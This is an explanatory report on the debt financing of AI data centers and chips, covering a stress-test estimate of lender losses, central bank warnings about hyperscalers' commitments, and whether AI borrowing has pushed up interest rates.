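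Falling share prices do not by themselves make a borrower default. A data center's owner can keep paying its lender if the tenant keeps paying rent. Loans secured on shares are affected soonest. Suppose a company borrows $50 million against $100 million of shares, and the lender requires the loan to stay below 60% of their value. If the shares fall to $60 million, the limit drops to $36 million, and the company must quickly repay $14 million or pledge more assets. Lenders that accept chips as collateral can also lend less against them once they lose value. Project loans tend to run into difficulty later, when a tenant's finances weaken, the borrower breaks the loan's conditions, or no lender will refinance a loan that has come due.

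Hepp expects strong investment-grade companies to face wider spreads rather than defaults. If the hyperscalers' bonds lost nothing, the remaining $545 billion of debt would lose 11% to 26% of its value. Nearly two-thirds of the record $108.7 billion issued in the fourth quarter of 2025 probably belongs to the safer group, because Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold those bonds in their own names. The bonds for Meta's Hyperion data center are closer to a project loan, though Meta's guarantee protects them.

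The estimate may already be too low, since Hepp warns that losses could grow as lending expands. Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve put outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion in October, excluding private credit. But much of the additional debt may come from strong companies, so losses need not grow in proportion.

### Who would lose first, and why Hepp does not expect another 2008

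Senior lenders to a project are repaid before junior lenders, so the two groups do not share losses equally. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, of which the owner pays $10 million, junior lenders provide $20 million and senior lenders $70 million. If the owner defaults and the building sells for $75 million, the senior lenders get all their money back, the junior lenders get $5 million and lose $15 million, and the owner loses everything. The senior lenders lose money only if the building sells for less than $70 million.

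In Hepp's test, private credit funds and funds that specialize in AI infrastructure hold most of the junior debt. Their investors, mainly pension plans and endowments, would therefore bear much of the permanent loss. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money. Private investors in business development companies, funds that lend to businesses, would lose money to a lesser extent. Banks and traditional insurers mostly hold senior debt. Hepp expects them to lose less in the end, although the market value of their holdings could fall a lot in the meantime.

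This is his main reason for thinking that a crash would not repeat 2008, when the losses hit banks that had borrowed heavily. If banks with $10 of assets for every $1 of capital lost $140 billion, they would have to shrink their assets by $1.4 trillion to restore that ratio. Private credit funds typically have only about $2 of assets for every $1 from investors, according to figures Jason Furman used in his reply to such worries. After the same loss, they could restore their ratio by shrinking by $280 billion, including the loss itself, so other borrowers would lose far less credit.

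Many of these lenders also do not depend on short-term loans that could suddenly be withdrawn. Hepp therefore expects a slow series of failed refinancings, delayed projects and restructured loans, with funds gradually admitting losses. The slow pace would give the financial system time to adjust, but it would also let funds keep reporting values that nobody had tested in a sale, so investors might not know how much they had lost.

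Hepp compares Broadcom's guarantee in the Anthropic chip deal with the promises of the bond insurers that backed complex debt before the 2008 crisis. If several AI developers stopped paying at the same time, lenders would all be selling used chips, which would lower prices and increase what Broadcom owed.

A pension plan could also lose money on Microsoft shares, a data center fund, a private credit fund and an insurer's bonds all at once, even if it reports them in four different categories. The $140 billion estimate covers only lenders' losses on the debt. It does not measure how much those investors would then cut their spending or lending elsewhere, which Zandi's argument depends on.

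### How the Bank of England's warnings changed

In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank thought a fall in share prices could then lead to losses on loans. Zandi made a similar argument that month.

By July, weaknesses in share prices, government debt and private credit had persisted and in some cases grown, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Investors were also using much more borrowed money in the stock market. If prices fall, investors who have borrowed may need to sell at once to repay their lenders, while others can wait for a recovery. This makes stock market problems harder to separate from debt problems.

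The Turkish newspaper article *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) reports that at the end of September, the Bank of England drew attention to $450 billion of debt financing AI investment worldwide, twice as much as a year earlier. That is far below the Federal Reserve's figure of $1.1 trillion, so the Bank probably counted a narrower group of borrowers or only recent borrowing.

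The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, thought that linked shocks had become more likely, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), published on 3 November. Linked shocks are dangerous because an investor who plans to sell government bonds if AI shares fall, for example, may find that government bonds have fallen too. The committee nevertheless left banks' capital buffer at 2% rather than raising it. Banks build up this buffer in good times so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad ones.

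The Bank of England's November report emphasized the connections between companies more. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread. The financing is circular because AI companies invest in their own customers and suppliers.

Changing expectations about AI companies' earnings had repeatedly moved markets, and investors had demanded wider spreads from the weaker AI borrowers, but the Bank had so far seen only limited effects on other markets. It considered the British financial system resilient. Its warning concerned the possible effects of a larger shock, and it did not report that lenders' losses had begun to harm the economy.

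### What the $4 trillion includes

The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to Faisal, the figure covers SpaceX as well as the usual five hyperscalers. It includes their existing debt, but most of it must be commitments to future payments, since the usual five owed only about $420 billion in March.

EconoTimes lists four kinds of commitment besides debt. Leases oblige companies to pay rent for data centers, some of them unfinished. Purchase commitments oblige them to buy chips, power or other supplies. Guarantees, like Meta's for Hyperion, oblige them to make up a loss if an asset turns out to be worth too little. Backup facilities provide money or other support if another source fails.

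Nvidia's deal with CoreWeave shows why such commitments matter to lenders. Hepp describes a $6.3 billion agreement from September 2025 under which Nvidia would buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, through early 2032. The agreement made CoreWeave's lenders safer because Nvidia took on some of the risk, and Nvidia did not have to borrow anything to do so. Nvidia is not one of the six companies in the Bank's total, but hyperscalers support weaker companies in similar ways.

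The $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses. Suppose Microsoft leases a data center for 15 years at $1 billion a year. It promises to pay $15 billion, but it also gets to use the building. If demand falls and Microsoft can rent the space to someone else for only $600 million a year, it loses $400 million a year, or $6 billion over the whole lease. It would lose the full $15 billion only if the building were useless from the first day.

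Later payments are also worth less today. At an interest rate of 5%, those 15 yearly payments of $1 billion are worth about $10.4 billion. In a similar estimate, the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of commitments at the five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia, according to Lichtenberg. The Fed did not adjust for the timing of payments, and warned that its figure was "not directly comparable" with debt. Leases that had not started made up more than $1 trillion of the total. The rest came from guarantees of assets' future value and from take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay even if it does not take the goods.

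Adding roughly $800 billion of debt at the same seven companies gives about $3.8 trillion. The two central banks reached similar totals, even though the Bank included SpaceX and the Federal Reserve included Broadcom and Nvidia. Their estimates differ more from that of S&P Global Ratings for leases that have not yet started. S&P's figure for the hyperscalers is lower, at about $675 billion, probably because it covered fewer companies or an earlier date.

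Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the seven companies' filings. It found that most of the total is the companies' own leases and orders, and that guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a data center campus in Ohio, could reach $105 billion, but Nvidia has to pay only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin, then shrinks over 20 years.

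Adding the $4 trillion to the debt of data center developers would also count some of the same money twice. For example, a developer may borrow $10 billion to build a data center and rely on Amazon's rent to repay its lenders. The total would then include both the developer's debt and Amazon's commitment to pay the rent.

However, the hyperscalers' low debt understates their obligations, because they must pay both bondholders and landlords from the same cash flow. The five companies' debt in 2025 equaled about nine months of operating cash flow, while the $4 trillion of commitments equals about seven years of it. The comparison is crude, because the companies will pay over many years and receive useful things in return, and the $4 trillion also covers SpaceX. But companies with long leases and chip orders cannot cut their costs quickly if AI revenue disappoints. According to Morningstar,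 the Bank warned that these commitments "could come under strain" if expectations for that revenue fell.

### Whether the Federal Reserve changed its view

The Federal Reserve's broad assessment hardly changed after January, when its staff considered the risk from asset prices elevated and the risk from debt moderate. In its May report, the Federal Reserve still considered asset valuations elevated. In November, it again described overall debt as moderate and share valuations as high, according to 樊. Corporate debt was shrinking slowly relative to the economy, despite the AI borrowing.

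The Federal Reserve's view of AI financing changed much more. In January, its staff expected technology companies to borrow more but thought they could handle the debt. Unlike the previous five editions, the November report had a section on data center debt. It examined how strong companies support weak ones. Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers pledge as collateral, and may own shares in the same customers. The Federal Reserve concluded that a downturn could hurt the strong companies much more than the debt on their balance sheets suggests.

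Governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He also warned that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who cannot tell which funds lent to a failed borrower may withdraw their money from all of them.

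Respondents to the Federal Reserve's survey also became more worried about AI. In the autumn of 2025, 30% named it as a risk to the financial system, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The share rose to 50% in the spring of 2026 and 87% in the autumn, when the survey had only 23 participants, 20 of whom named AI. Some had risks other than debt in mind. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) mentions cyberattacks and a fall in share prices after disappointing AI earnings, as well as complex financing.

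The report's findings on lenders partly support Hepp's conclusion. High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt, while banks have capital near record levels. But the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI financing, almost as much as all the debt in Hepp's test. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), this includes their business with large technology companies, private credit funds and utilities. A bank that lends to Microsoft or to a power company is unlikely to lose much in an AI crash, so the total is a poor measure of possible losses. With this much exposure, however, Hepp's conclusion depends on the banks' loans being as safe as they look.

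Life insurers are a more obvious weakness. They hold some of the riskier debt, and the largest have borrowed heavily relative to their capital, as Federal Reserve staff had noted in January. Hedge funds' borrowing had reached its highest level since the data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for much of it. Losses on AI could force these funds to sell other investments. Some private lenders were already limiting withdrawals, although loans to software companies probably explain part of their trouble.

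Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun to model several futures for AI, from an economic boom to a disappointment. Their results could eventually provide an official estimate of how losses on AI would affect credit and jobs, which Zandi's warning lacks.

### How AI borrowing could raise everyone's interest rates

In January, Torsten Slok of Apollo warned that companies and the US government would compete for the same investors, which could raise interest rates even if no company defaulted. According to Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, the economist Ed Yardeni argued in August that this was already happening. He thought companies were crowding out the government, the reverse of what economists usually worry about.

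Yardeni noted that US companies had sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. Investors would normally demand wider spreads to buy so many bonds, but spreads had barely moved. He concluded that the extra borrowing had pushed up Treasury yields instead. For example, if Treasury yields rise from 4% to 4.5% and Alphabet's from 5% to 5.5%, the spread is still one percentage point, but both the government and Alphabet pay more to borrow.

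As evidence, Yardeni pointed out that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries, net of sales, over the previous year. This fits his argument but does not prove it, because they may have avoided Treasuries for other reasons, such as the government's growing debt. His total for bond sales also looks too high for investment-grade bonds alone, since by Bloomberg's count those sales did not pass $1.75 trillion until late October. Hyperscalers were also paying wider spreads by the summer, even though the market average had hardly changed.

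Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described many corporate borrowers as "almost yield-agnostic", because they expect AI to earn far more than the interest will cost. High yields might therefore not slow their borrowing. A company that expects to earn 20% on a data center, for example, will borrow at 6% as readily as at 5%. If AI companies do not cut back when rates rise, rates have to rise further until other borrowers do, such as families buying homes.

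The possible cost is large because the federal government owes $40 trillion. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in interest rates would add about $40 billion a year to its interest bill once it had replaced all its old debt at the new rate. It would then have to borrow more to pay the interest, which could push yields up again. Higher long-term rates would also reduce the value of the bonds that banks own. The Federal Reserve found that banks already had large losses on their bonds, although they need not realize them unless they sell.

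In November, the Bank of England made the argument more cautiously, saying that AI investment increases demand for capital and "may be contributing" to higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates worldwide. The Bank referred to investment, not only to bonds. If Alphabet sold some of its Treasuries to pay for a data center, other investors would have to buy them, and yields might rise without Alphabet borrowing anything. Some of the pressure that people blame on technology debt would therefore remain if the companies used their own money.

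Yields also rose in 2026 for reasons largely unrelated to AI. War in the Middle East made energy more expensive and added to inflation. The US budget deficit was heading for $2 trillion, the economy kept growing and investors expected central banks to keep interest rates higher. In France, political uncertainty and worries about public finances played a larger part, and hedge funds made the rise worse by selling government bonds.

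Britain provides some evidence against crowding out as the main cause of higher yields. If investors had too many bonds to buy, they would probably demand a higher term premium, the extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The Bank found that British yields had risen mainly because investors expected higher official interest rates, not because of a higher term premium. The United States could be different, since the hyperscalers borrow most there. But AI may also have raised US yields by keeping the economy strong, which gives the Federal Reserve less reason to cut rates.

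Corporate borrowing could still explain more of the change in American yields than its size suggests. The federal deficit was already close to $2 trillion in January, so it cannot by itself have raised the supply of new bonds much during the year. By Yardeni's figures, companies sold about $360 billion more bonds in seven months than in the same months of 2025. Some of those bonds only replaced old debt, so the net addition was smaller.

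### Fitch's scenario of a 35% fall in US shares

Fitch Ratings modeled what would happen if US share prices fell by 35% in six months, other markets fell by 15% and investors lost confidence. The American economy would shrink by 0.6% in 2027, and world growth would drop below 1%, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. In the second quarter of 2027, American output would be 1.5% lower than a year earlier. Canada and Mexico, which sell a lot to the United States, would each lose more than 2% of their output.

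All of this starts with share prices rather than losses on debt. Fitch expects inflation to fall and central banks to cut interest rates, which would help technology companies and their lenders by making debts easier to refinance.

In Fitch's scenario, debt is mainly a factor that could make the outcome worse. Fitch says the economy would suffer more if financial conditions tightened further than it assumes, which could happen if lenders took large losses and became cautious. The scenario therefore supports Zandi's view that an AI crash could hurt the whole economy, but not his claim that debt is what makes it dangerous. It also doesn't show how much lenders would add to the damage. The effect of falling share prices alone is uncertain too, because S&P Global assumed an even larger fall and still expected the United States to avoid a recession.

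The companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week in November 2026, according to Morningstar. That is about 30% to 40% of the loss in Hepp's stress test. Hedge funds had made recent market moves worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. It warned that in a more severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds. Share prices then partly recovered, so the episode did not show whether weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave could refinance their debts after a long slump.
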